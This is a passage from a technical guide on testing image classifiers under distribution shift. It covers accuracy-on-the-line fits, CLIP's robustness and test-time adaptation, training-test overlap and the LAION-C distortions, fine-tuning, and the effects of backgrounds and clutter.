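The published method fits the line to rescaled accuracies, because a straight line in plain percentages can predict impossible values. Recht's line, for example, predicts an accuracy below zero for any model that scores under about 18% on ImageNet. Taori's group replaced each accuracy a with its logit, ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Recht's group tried a similar rescaling, the probit, and found that a line fitted the data better with it than with plain percentages.

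The choice between a straight line and a probit line matters most at the ends of the scale. Fisher vectors scored 24.1% on ImageNetV2, where the straight line predicts 18.8% and a probit line drawn through only AlexNet and PNASNet predicts 25.3%. For a model that scores 80% on ImageNet, the two lines nearly agree, predicting 68.6% and 68.7%. At 90%, the straight line predicts 79.7% and the probit line predicts 81.6%, so a new model that scored 81% on ImageNetV2 would be above the straight line but below the probit line.

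Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why accuracies might fall on a line at all. Give each classifier a single skill s, and let the difficulty of the pictures in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If the chance of a correct answer depends only on skill minus difficulty, then

probit of accuracy = (s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1)

In this model, classifiers differ only in their skill, s, so their rescaled accuracies on any two test sets lie on a straight line. Harder pictures lower the line, and more varied pictures make it flatter. The model is meant as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but it suggests that the line is less trustworthy when classifiers are good at different kinds of picture, because one number can't then describe their skill.

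Taori's group tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and fitted the lines to the 78 models trained in the standard way. The others included 86 designed to be robust and 30 trained on much more data. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the line accounted for nearly all the variation among the standard models (r² of 1.00 and 0.95).

Most of the robust designs helped with the synthetic changes they were meant for, but this rarely carried over to natural shifts. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to ImageNet-C's kind of corruption had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For deliberately deceptive changes, the correlation was −0.05. One exception was a training method based on altered images, which gained 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, where the shift is also in style and texture.

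More training data was the only thing that helped on several natural shifts, but it didn't help reliably. Of two models trained on the same 300 million images, one dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, less than the 8.6 the line predicted, while the other had slightly negative effective robustness. Training on smaller parts of ImageNet lowered both accuracies, but the models stayed on the line.

High effective robustness doesn't always mean higher accuracy on shifted images. Models trained to resist deceptive changes gave steadier answers across neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos. But their accuracy on the hardest frames was 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without this training. Their effective robustness was positive because they had lost so much standard accuracy that the line predicted an even worse result. Taori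 and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique causes. A technique is useful only if its effective and relative robustness are both positive.

### When the line fails

The pattern also holds beyond ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found a close linear fit between accuracy on the original test images and accuracy on new ones, including satellite images from later years and several newly collected versions of CIFAR-10. Training for longer, on more of the same data or with different settings mostly moved a model along the line.

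The line fitted very poorly for slides of breast tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with about 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the scatter. A hospital that chose its model by standard accuracy could have ended up with a model at either extreme. The line also fitted poorly for some synthetic changes, such as random noise added to CIFAR-10 pictures.

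Camera traps are somewhere in between. The line explained 88% of the variation in accuracy at new cameras for models first trained on ImageNet, but 54% for models trained only on camera-trap images, and the two groups followed different lines. Miller and colleagues also found a weaker relationship when they split the same wildlife pictures into training and test images differently. A tester who put both groups of models on one plot could mistake the effect of ImageNet training for the effect of a special robustness technique.

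One reason a line based on overall accuracy can fail is that an average can hide differences between subgroups. Suppose 90% of the test pictures were taken by day. One classifier gets 90% right both by day and by night, while another gets 98% right by day and 18% by night, so both score 90% overall. At a new site where half the pictures were taken at night, the first still scores 90% and the second scores 58%, but the line would predict the same score for both.

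The problem gets worse when training images contain a misleading cue, a feature that tends to appear with a category but doesn't define it. The classifier may then do well on the subgroup where the cue matches the category and badly where it doesn't. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the accuracies on different subgroups then follow a moon-shaped curve instead of a line.

Wrong training labels can reverse the relationship between accuracy on the standard test and accuracy on the shifted one. In one experiment, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour usually indicated the right answer in training but did so less often in the shifted test. Models that did better on the standard test also did better on the shifted one when the training labels were correct, but did worse on it when some labels were wrong and the models had trained long enough to memorise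 them. Stopping training early restored the usual pattern. The reversal required all three of a misleading cue, wrong labels and memorisation, but large collections of web or camera-trap pictures could easily have the first two.

These failures also affect methods for estimating accuracy without labels. An ecologist at a new site has plenty of pictures but usually no labels, and can still measure how often two classifiers agree. When accuracy follows a line, agreement between pairs of neural networks tends to follow the same line, so the ecologist can use the slope and intercept from agreement to predict accuracy. With a misleading cue, *Accuracy on the Curve* found agreement above the accuracy curve, so the predicted accuracy would be too high.

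*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared a range of such label-free methods and found that they failed on subgroups defined by a strong misleading cue. They still ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79, on subgroups without such a cue, which were the separate categories of a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The failures therefore seem to come from the cue rather than the division into subgroups. Testers often don't know whether there is a cue, so it is worth labelling at least a few hundred pictures from the new site, spread over as many cameras as possible.

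### Recent scores and test-time adaptation

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, tested one model, CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder, on most of these sets. They ran it unmodified and then with more than 20 kinds of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model or its answers using the unlabelled images it receives in use. The model dates from 2021 and is far from the best available, but many researchers still use it to compare methods.

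| Method | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | Sketch | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.7% | 60.9% | 47.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% | 25.5% |
| TPS | 70.3% | 64.0% | 58.4% | 79.3% | 50.3% | 27.4% |
| DoTA | 70.7% | 63.7% | 58.4% | 77.7% | 50.3% | 25.8% |
| ZERO | 68.9% | 63.3% | 56.1% | 76.7% | 47.7% | 23.0% |
| BATCLIP | 66.9% | 60.9% | 48.6% | 76.0% | 44.3% | 30.9% |

Even without adaptation, CLIP is well above Recht's line. A model with 66.7% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 53.9% on ImageNetV2, but CLIP gets 60.9%. Web-scale training generally lifts models above the line, possibly because the training data already includes similar pictures. Newer corruption sets such as LAION-C use distortions meant to be unfamiliar even to web-trained models.

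The methods in the table work differently. TPS makes many altered copies of a picture, keeps the ones on which CLIP is most confident, and shifts the categories' text encodings to make the answers on those copies more decisive. ZERO uses similar copies but only takes a vote among CLIP's answers. DoTA keeps running statistics on what each category's pictures look like. BATCLIP adjusts the layers inside CLIP that rescale its internal signals.

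TPS raised CLIP's average accuracy on the four natural shifts from 57.2% to 63.0%. Part of this is general improvement, since accuracy on ImageNet itself rose by 3.6 points. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose by only about 3 points, so CLIP ended up 6.2 points above Recht's line, down from 7.0. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by more than 10 points.

No method was best everywhere. BATCLIP did little for most of the natural shifts but raised accuracy on corrupted images by 5 points. DeYO, another method that adjusts the rescaling layers, reached 35.0% on ImageNet-C and only 57.9% on the natural shifts. This makes sense if noise and blur mainly disturb the statistics of the image signal, which those layers control. Some methods did serious harm, and two left CLIP with less than 5% accuracy on ImageNet-C.

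Many methods train the model to be more confident in its current answers, which is called entropy minimisation. If most of those answers are wrong, this reinforces the errors. Kim, Hwang and Cho (2026), in *Bridging CLIP with DINO*, found that a simple version lowered CLIP's accuracy on pictures with heavy Gaussian noise from 11.1% to 5.2%. Their method adds a second image model trained without text, ignores pictures with the least certain predictions, and discourages the model from giving the same few answers. It raised average accuracy across ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at the highest severity from 24.5% to 36.9%, which still left the model wrong on nearly two thirds of the pictures.

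A method that keeps its changes to the model from one picture to the next can also fail gradually. When Huang and colleagues ran one method without resetting the model, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 pictures and ended near 3%. Resetting the model after every picture prevented this.

Benchmarks usually present categories in random order and in roughly equal numbers, but camera traps don't. Kim and colleagues lower the score of any category that the model has recently predicted often, because they assume that all categories are about equally common. More than a quarter of Fergus's British photographs showed roe deer, and these came in bursts, so this correction could turn right answers into wrong ones. Huang's group tested streams in which pictures of the same category arrive together. Most methods scored close to plain CLIP and got worse as the clustering increased. Anyone who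 wants to use test-time adaptation in the field should test it on pictures in the order the cameras took them.

### Common mistakes

In the table above, CLIP scores 74.0% on ImageNet-R and 66.7% on ImageNet. ImageNet-R covers 200 categories and ImageNet 1,000, so CLIP probably scored higher on ImageNet-R because it had fewer wrong names to choose from. The scores therefore don't show that CLIP recognises cartoons and sculptures better than photographs. To measure the effect of the images, the tester has to recompute the ImageNet score on the same 200 categories, as Taori and colleagues did for their comparisons. If a model scores 80% on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, 90% on the 200 and 60% on the shifted pictures, the drop is 30 points, while using the 1,000-category score would give only 20.

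A classifier should have the same possible answers on both sets of images being compared. A supervised classifier tested on 200 categories can either choose among those 200 or keep all 1,000 possible answers. CNS-Bench shows pictures of 100 categories and keeps all 1,000 answers, which is harder than choosing among the 100. The scoring rule should also be the same for both sets. The test with blind people's photographs accepts any object that is in the picture, while the ImageNet scores used for comparison accept only one label per picture. Those scores also cover all 1,000 categories. The drops of 15.7 to 42.3 points on this test therefore mix several effects, although mismatched scoring is unlikely to explain a fall from 87% to 57%.

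Averaging over several shifted sets can also hide differences in difficulty. Huang's natural-shift average gives equal weight to two sets with 200 categories and two with 1,000. A 10-point gain on ImageNet-A therefore raises the average as much as a 10-point gain on ImageNetV2, even though the gain on ImageNetV2 is far harder to achieve. It is better to report the sets separately.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the model, method and test set have the same names. For BATCLIP on the same kind of CLIP model, Huang and colleagues report 76.0% on ImageNet-R and 44.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, while Kim and colleagues report 72.6% and 39.9%. These gaps are larger than many published improvements. Settings can account for them, since varying only the learning rate in Huang's tests changed TPS's accuracy by up to 7.1 points. Testers should choose settings, as well as the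 wording of category names, using pictures outside the test set.

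## Checking whether the test images are new to the model

A high score on sketches is evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of image only if its training data contained no sketches. Training data collected from the web usually contains them. In one experiment, removing drawings, paintings and similar images from the training data cut accuracy on such images by about half.

### What made CLIP robust

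*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the 2021 paper that introduced CLIP, reported large gains on the shifted ImageNet test sets. The table compares a small version of CLIP with ResNet-101, a supervised classifier trained on ImageNet. The scores come from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

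| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.2% | 65.6% | 27.6% | 39.8% | 4.5% | 36.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 63.4% | 56.0% | 42.3% | 69.2% | 31.4% | 44.1% |

CLIP was 14 points worse on ImageNet but 15 points better on sketches and 29 points better on ImageNet-R's art and cartoons. (ImageNet-A flatters CLIP, because its makers chose images that a close relative of ResNet-101 got wrong.)

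CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their source, the use of text in training, the use of written category names in testing, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each image to its own text.

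"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" isolates the effect of text by comparing two models trained on the same 463,622 ImageNet training images. One was trained with the images' original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags, which had been recovered for the study, and the other with category labels. When accuracy under distribution shift is plotted against standard accuracy, both models fall on roughly the same line, and neither comes close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

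They also tried the reverse, keeping the web images and removing nearly all the text. They started from a network trained on 15 million Flickr images without captions, then trained it to recognize ImageNet's categories using the 11% of images whose captions contained exactly one category name. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection with full captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

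The other possible causes did not explain the robustness either. Changing the wording of the category names affected accuracy, but any gain in effective robustness was no larger than mixing in random guesses would produce. Models trained with contrastive losses on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness. Taori's and Miller's groups had already found that training on fewer images from the same source lowers accuracy without moving a model off the line. The remaining explanation was the source of the images. Text still helps indirectly, because captions let developers train on varied web images that nobody has sorted into categories.

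Fang's experiments don't show why the web images helped. CLIP may have learned more general features from the variety of the images, or the images may have included the kinds used in the tests.

### Removing images that resemble the test

CLIP's developers looked for test images in their training data. Across 35 datasets, they found a median overlap of 2.2%, which rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 points. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) objects that this check assumes the overlapping images are like the rest of the test set. If they were harder, for example, their difficulty would partly hide the benefit of training on them. The check also looked only for duplicates, but a model can benefit from training on a sketch that resembles a test image.

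OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained their own CLIP models on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images with text. LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch and none of those in ObjectNet. Their CLIP model was right on about 35% of the sketches with no close match in the training data and on up to 69% of those with a duplicate. Overlap also occurs within ImageNet, whose training images include near-duplicates of 2.7% of its validation images.

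That difference could arise without copying, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and better represented on the web. The group therefore found the ImageNet training image most similar to each test image, deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one, and trained again. Deleting 8.3 million of about 200 million training images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. Deleting 5.7 million for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same ImageNet accuracy, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

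However, this method deletes only the sketches that resemble a test image and leaves thousands of others in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore removed whole styles in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION images as photographs, "renditions" such as drawings and paintings, or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the dataset. At least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 deletions were renditions.

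They then trained CLIP on 57 million photographs and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions. The scores below are averages over several test sets, from which they had removed images of the wrong style.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
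| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Most of CLIP's ability to recognise renditions came from training on renditions. On most of the rendition sets, the model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate as one trained on random LAION images, and this ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. The group expects this ratio to hold for larger collections too. That is plausible, but some current models train on billions of images, far more than the group tested.

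On the unusual photographs in ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, however, CLIP had about the same effective robustness whether or not its training data included renditions. Its advantage on those sets must come from something else, possibly the variety of web photographs or training photographs that resemble the test images.

Training on some styles also helps models recognise others. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) left one style out of a varied training set and found that CLIP trained on the rest recognised the omitted style better than a model trained almost entirely on photographs. Web-trained models can therefore generalise somewhat to new styles, though less than their scores on familiar styles suggest.

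How much this matters depends on what the model will be used for. Someone who needs to classify sketches benefits from a model that has trained on sketches, and the test score is a fair guide as long as the model hasn't trained on the test images themselves. The same score is much weaker evidence that the model will handle an unfamiliar kind of image, such as those from a new type of infrared camera.

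### Comparing models with different training data

Differences in training data also complicate comparisons of effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test exceeds the accuracy predicted from its score on one standard test, usually ImageNet. Models trained on ImageNet have an advantage on that standard test. A web-trained model tends to score lower on it, so its predicted accuracy on the shifted test is also low, and the model appears robust when it exceeds that prediction.

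*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the standard test can reverse which models appear more robust. The study compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on Flickr images, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The Flickr models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the standard test was drawn from the Flickr collection.

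Their remedy is to use one standard test from each training source and fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(shifted accuracy) = a × logit(ImageNet accuracy) + b × logit(web-test accuracy) + c

Taori's group used the same logit rescaling. The fit determines a, b and c, and the plane's prediction then replaces the line's in calculating effective robustness. The labels for the web test came from matching captions with ImageNet's category names.

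CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION images had an average effective robustness of 6.0 points when ImageNet was the only standard test, and zero when both standard tests were used. On ImageNet-R, the typical prediction error fell from 9.2 points to 1.3. Some ready-made CLIP models trained on LAION still scored 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R, compared with 39.8 points above the line under the original method.

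Web training may still help with art and sketches. A test drawn from LAION probably contains some of both, so a model that has learned them scores higher on that web test, and the plane then predicts a higher accuracy on the shifted test. The corrected measure shows whether a model does better than its accuracy on both kinds of familiar image would suggest. Testers can't apply it directly to a model with secret training data, because they have no standard test that matches that data.

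### LAION-C: distortions meant to be new

Another approach is to make images that are unlikely to be in any training set. ImageNet-C's blur and noise no longer qualify, since the web is full of blurred and noisy pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six stranger distortions, each at five intensities. It applies them to ImageNet validation images from 285 categories, merged into 16 broad ones such as dog, boat and tool. Each broad category has 273 images, so the test has more than 130,000 pictures across all distortions and intensities.

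The study compared 19 people with 58 vision models and two multimodal language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In each trial, a person viewed a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The participants practised on other distortions, so the ones in the test were new to them. Each person completed 600 trials, for a total of 11,400.

| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best model |
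|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent vertical strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
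| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with small patches of other images | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best model, a version of EVA, averaged 67.5%. GPT-4o averaged 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, and an ordinary ResNet-50 19.9%. Both multimodal models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would perform.

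Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is newer to web-trained models than ImageNet-C is:

- **Searches.** When they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and related terms, they easily found similar pictures. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C is familiar, but it doesn't show that LAION-C is new. Photo mosaics and glitch art also exist on the web, although they are much rarer than blur.
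- **Difficulty.** Models do well on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, with similar scores, while their scores on LAION-C are lower and more varied. But the group set the highest intensities so that either people or a standard vision model would do no better than chance, which makes low scores partly a product of the design.
- **Distance between encodings.** The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the average and spread of two image collections' encodings, and a larger value means that they differ more. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This is the most direct of the three, but a difference between whole collections can't rule out that LAION contains some similar images.

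Together they make it likely that LAION-C is less familiar, without proving that any particular distortion is absent from the training data.

Low scores would mean little if the distortions had destroyed the information needed to recognise the objects. The group checked this by training one model on other ImageNet pictures with the same distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the pictures were still recognisable in principle. Its accuracy on the strongest mosaics was still only 48%.

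The best models were far ahead of the best people on the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, and roughly level with them on the other three distortions. However, each person saw only two of the six distortions, so only about six people attempted each one. The best human score might have been higher with more people or more viewing time.

Models may also succeed without recognising the object. At the highest intensity, stickers covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models used the background visible between them. People and models also tended to make different mistakes. A model can therefore outscore people on LAION-C and still fail on pictures that people find easy.

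A more basic objection is that LAION-C's distortions, such as a thousand stars and circles covering a deer, don't occur in real camera images. Li and colleagues chose artificial distortions to stand in for problems that nobody has anticipated. LAION-C is therefore useful for comparing how models handle unfamiliar input, but its scores can't predict accuracy at a particular site, where fog, mud on the lens and unusual poses matter more.

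Sixteen categories is also very few. A model that mistakes a whipsnake for a ribbon snake still gets full credit for "snake", and random guessing would score about 6%. Distortions that remove fine detail might lower accuracy much more when the model must choose among 1,000 species. A tester with a long list of categories can apply the same distortions to their own pictures and keep every category.

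### Keeping robustness after fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a web-trained model (train it further on pictures for a particular task), which can make it less robust. When CLIP's developers fitted a new ImageNet classifier to their best model's features, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly.

In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on one of eight shifted versions of ImageNet, measured how much its accuracy changed on the other seven, and repeated this for each version. Fine-tuning generally lowered accuracy on the other sets. Before fine-tuning, a model trained on LAION-2B (about 2 billion web images) scored 68.8% on ImageNet-R, while one trained only on ImageNet scored 38.0%. Yet after fine-tuning on small datasets, models with the largest and most varied training data could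 end up the least robust.

All the models had the same learning rate and ten passes through the new images, so gentler settings might have preserved more of the web-trained models' robustness. Overlap between training and test images is a concern here too, because three of the eight versions consist of altered ImageNet validation images. If a model is fine-tuned on drawings made from those photographs and then tested on cartoons made from them, the test images are partly the same pictures it was trained on.

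One remedy is to average the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. A method called WiSE-FT computes each weight as

new weight = (1 − α) × weight before + α × weight after

where α is between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.20 to 0.30 and α is 0.5, the new weight is 0.25. A related method, called a model soup, averages several fine-tuned versions. Either way the result is a single model, so it costs no more to run.

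Shi and colleagues tried WiSE-FT on LAION-trained CLIP models fine-tuned for ImageNet. With two standard tests, average effective robustness was 2.0 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.7 after WiSE-FT's weight averaging. The improvement was about 5 points on ImageNet-R but less than 1 on ImageNetV2. Shi and colleagues are cautious about this result because it is unclear which data an averaged model should be considered to have been trained on.

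In Hwang's tests, the best method overall was to average four models: the original, an ordinary fine-tuned version, and two fine-tuned with penalties for forgetting. For the models trained on LAION-2B, retraining only the final layer worked better. Testers should choose between these methods, and set α, using separate images that include some from the conditions they expect to meet.

### When the training data are secret

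Commercial developers rarely publish their training images, so a tester usually can't search them for overlap with the test images. A public collection such as LAION can serve as a rough substitute. If it contains many pictures like the test images, the model has probably trained on similar ones. Finding none is weaker evidence that the test images are new to the model, because the developer may have used other sources.

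**Newly taken images** are the best way to rule out copies. An ecologist can set up cameras at new sites after the model's release and keep the pictures offline until the test. If accuracy is lower than on an older public set, the model may have trained on the old pictures, or the new ones may be harder, as happened with ImageNetV2. A reference model helps to separate these explanations if its training data are known and include neither set. Suppose the secret model falls from 92% to 80% while the reference model falls from 75% to 72%. This suggests that the secret model had an advantage on the old pictures, possibly from training on them. If both fall by similar amounts, harder pictures are the more likely explanation.

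New photographs can still be of a familiar kind. For example, a photograph of a deer taken last week may look much like thousands already on the web. High accuracy on such photographs shows that the model works on new pictures of that kind, which is often all the ecologist needs to know. It does not show that the model would work on a different kind.

**Dated images** take less work to obtain, because many projects already have them. The tester splits an archive at the model's training cut-off date and compares the model's results on the two parts, using the same cameras, species and seasons. Each picture is dated by when it first became public, so a recently posted copy of an old photograph doesn't count as new. CLIP's developers could treat ObjectNet as new because its pictures appeared after they had collected their training data. ObjectNet has now been public for years, so it can't be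 assumed to be new to a model trained today. The method also depends on the developer giving an accurate cut-off date and not updating the model afterwards.

**Unusual distortions** test whether a model can classify kinds of images it probably wasn't trained on. A newly invented distortion is best, since LAION-C is now public and later models may be trained on it. The tester should confirm that people can still recognise the objects, then increase the distortion in steps, keeping the list of possible answers the same. A steep fall in accuracy shows that the model depends on details that the distortion removes. A small fall shows that it tolerates that distortion, and perhaps similar ones, but the model still needs to be tested on photographs from the place where it will be used.

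Images that are rare in a model's training data can still be easy for people to classify. CLIP scored only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which was worse than a simple classifier working directly on the pixels. CLIP's developers found almost no similar images in its training data. Testers can look for images in their own field that people classify easily but that are scarce on the web, such as pictures from a thermal camera or a microscope.

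## Testing cluttered scenes and misleading backgrounds

A classifier that recognises a deer in a close-up may miss the same deer when it is far away, behind a bush or on a beach. "Clutter" can refer to any of four different problems:

- The picture contains several objects from the list, such as a deer and a fox, so a correct answer may not match the single label.
- The object is small. Standard software shrinks a photograph to about 256 pixels on its shorter side, so a deer a tenth as tall as a landscape photograph ends up about 26 pixels tall. The software then trims the edges, which may remove the deer altogether.
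- Something covers part of the object. A bush may hide exactly the features that distinguish two species.
- The background is a misleading cue. If most of the cows in the training pictures stood in pastures, pasture itself raises the score for "cow".

### How the surroundings affect the score

Many encoders compute a list of numbers for each patch of the picture, then pool these lists into the single list f(x). The simplest way to pool is to average. With N patches whose lists are p₁ to p_N, the score becomes an average over the whole picture:

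score of c = (w_c · p₁ + … + w_c · p_N) ÷ N

Suppose a classifier divides a picture into 196 patches and adds up their scores. Each patch of deer favours "deer" over "cow" by 5 points, and each patch of pasture favours "cow" by 0.5. If the deer fills 20 patches, it contributes 100 points against the pasture's 88, and the answer is "deer". If it fills only 15, the totals are 75 and 90.5, and the answer is "cow", although each patch of deer is as clear as before. A bush that hides five patches of deer has much the same effect. Small size, partial concealment and a misleading background therefore make each other worse.

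In real networks, though, each patch's list already contains information from other parts of the picture. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) gives an example from an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object and names it. The detector called a partly visible cat a zebra. Blanking everything outside the box made no difference, but also blanking the cat's surroundings inside the box changed the answer to "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed the answer to "dog".

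### Experiments with moved objects and swapped backgrounds

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* measured how much cropping pictures to the animal helps a classifier in unfamiliar places. The classifier learned 15 kinds of animal from ten cameras in the American Southwest. Its error rate was 19.1% on pictures taken by the same cameras on other days and 41.0% on pictures from nine new cameras. When it was trained and tested on cropped pictures, the error rates were 8.1% and 19.6%. Cropping more than halved both rates, but the rate at new cameras was still more than twice the rate at familiar ones. Cropped pictures still contain some background, and lighting and camera angle also differ between sites. Beery and colleagues later proposed using a general animal detector first, then training a classifier on a smaller set of local pictures.

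Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, separated objects from backgrounds more directly. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad categories, such as dog, insect and vehicle, cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% when the new background came from the object's own category, and 76.3% when it came from a random category. Only the 6-point drop between the last two scores measures the harm from a mismatched category. The 14-point drop between the first two probably comes largely from the cutting and pasting, so comparing random backgrounds with the original pictures would make that harm look about three times as large.

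Backgrounds alone carried a lot of information. Networks trained on pictures with the object removed classified about 40 to 50% of the original pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found at least one that changed the network's answer to the background's category. The failure rate in use should be much lower, because an object counted even if only one of the many backgrounds tried had this effect.

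Rosenfeld and colleagues tested whether adding an object to a picture disrupts how a detector recognizes the other objects. When they pasted an elephant into a living room, the detector sometimes missed the elephant or called it a chair, and sometimes stopped detecting a cup elsewhere in the room. They then slid pasted objects across 29 pictures in small steps. With a fairly loose standard for matching the old and new bounding boxes, the pasted object changed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. The figure was 4.5% when they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the original ones, so most of the disruption came from covering. Some of the rest may be specific to detectors, which discard overlapping boxes, so losing one box can bring back another.

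Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, graded how closely objects relate to their backgrounds instead of sorting backgrounds into matching and mismatched. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures and pasted in others that were increasingly unrelated to the original. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points from the most to the least related objects, and all 35 models, including CLIP, showed the decline. Some backgrounds, mostly indoor and other human settings, went against the trend. The scale comes from the weights of ImageNet classifiers, so "unrelated" means unrelated by the classifiers' own measure, and distances based on WordNet gave a different curve.

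Natural backgrounds also help classifiers. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower when the object appeared alone on a black, white or random-noise background. A classifier that ignored the background completely would therefore not necessarily do better.

Bersch and colleagues also examined one vision transformer, a network that combines information from image patches into a summary it uses to choose its final answer. In some errors, many patches pointed to the right object, but the summary moved away from it in the last layer. The right category was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that could promote the second-choice answer when the patches supporting it formed a compact cluster raised accuracy by 5.7 points. This gain is probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the rule's settings using the same pictures. In most of the extra errors on unrelated backgrounds,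 few patches pointed to the object at all, so pooling the patches into a summary was not the main problem.

### Finding the object and recognising it

A classifier may fail on a cluttered picture because it cannot recognise the object or because it gives too much weight to other parts of the picture. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, tried to separate these causes by zooming. They resized each picture to 36 scales and took nine crops at each, giving 324 versions. They counted a picture as solved if the classifier got any version right.

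| Network | ImageNet, standard crop | ImageNet, best of 324 | Sketches, standard crop | Sketches, best of 324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.8% | 93.5% | 10.1% | 29.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 98.6% | 22.9% | 47.6% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 82.0% | 98.8% | 58.2% | 89.0% |

Trying 324 different names out of 1,000 would solve 32.4% of pictures by chance, far below AlexNet's 93.5%. With only the 36 most useful crops, AlexNet still solved 89.7%, compared with 3.6% by chance. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that much of the progress since AlexNet may have come from learning where to look. On the sketches, however, AlexNet did no better than chance even with the best crop, so framing was not its main difficulty there.

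However, the best-of-324 score uses the correct label to choose the crop, which no classifier can do in practice. Without the label, the gain is much smaller. Test-time adaptation with 16 random crops of each picture raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to only 77.5%.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, similarly found that removing the background helps only if the software keeps the right object. They used a segmentation model to outline everything in a picture, then had CLIP classify each outlined region on a grey background. On Xiao's pictures with random backgrounds, CLIP scored 91.9% without outlines, 95.2% when the correct label determined which region to use, and 88.6% when an automatic rule chose the region.

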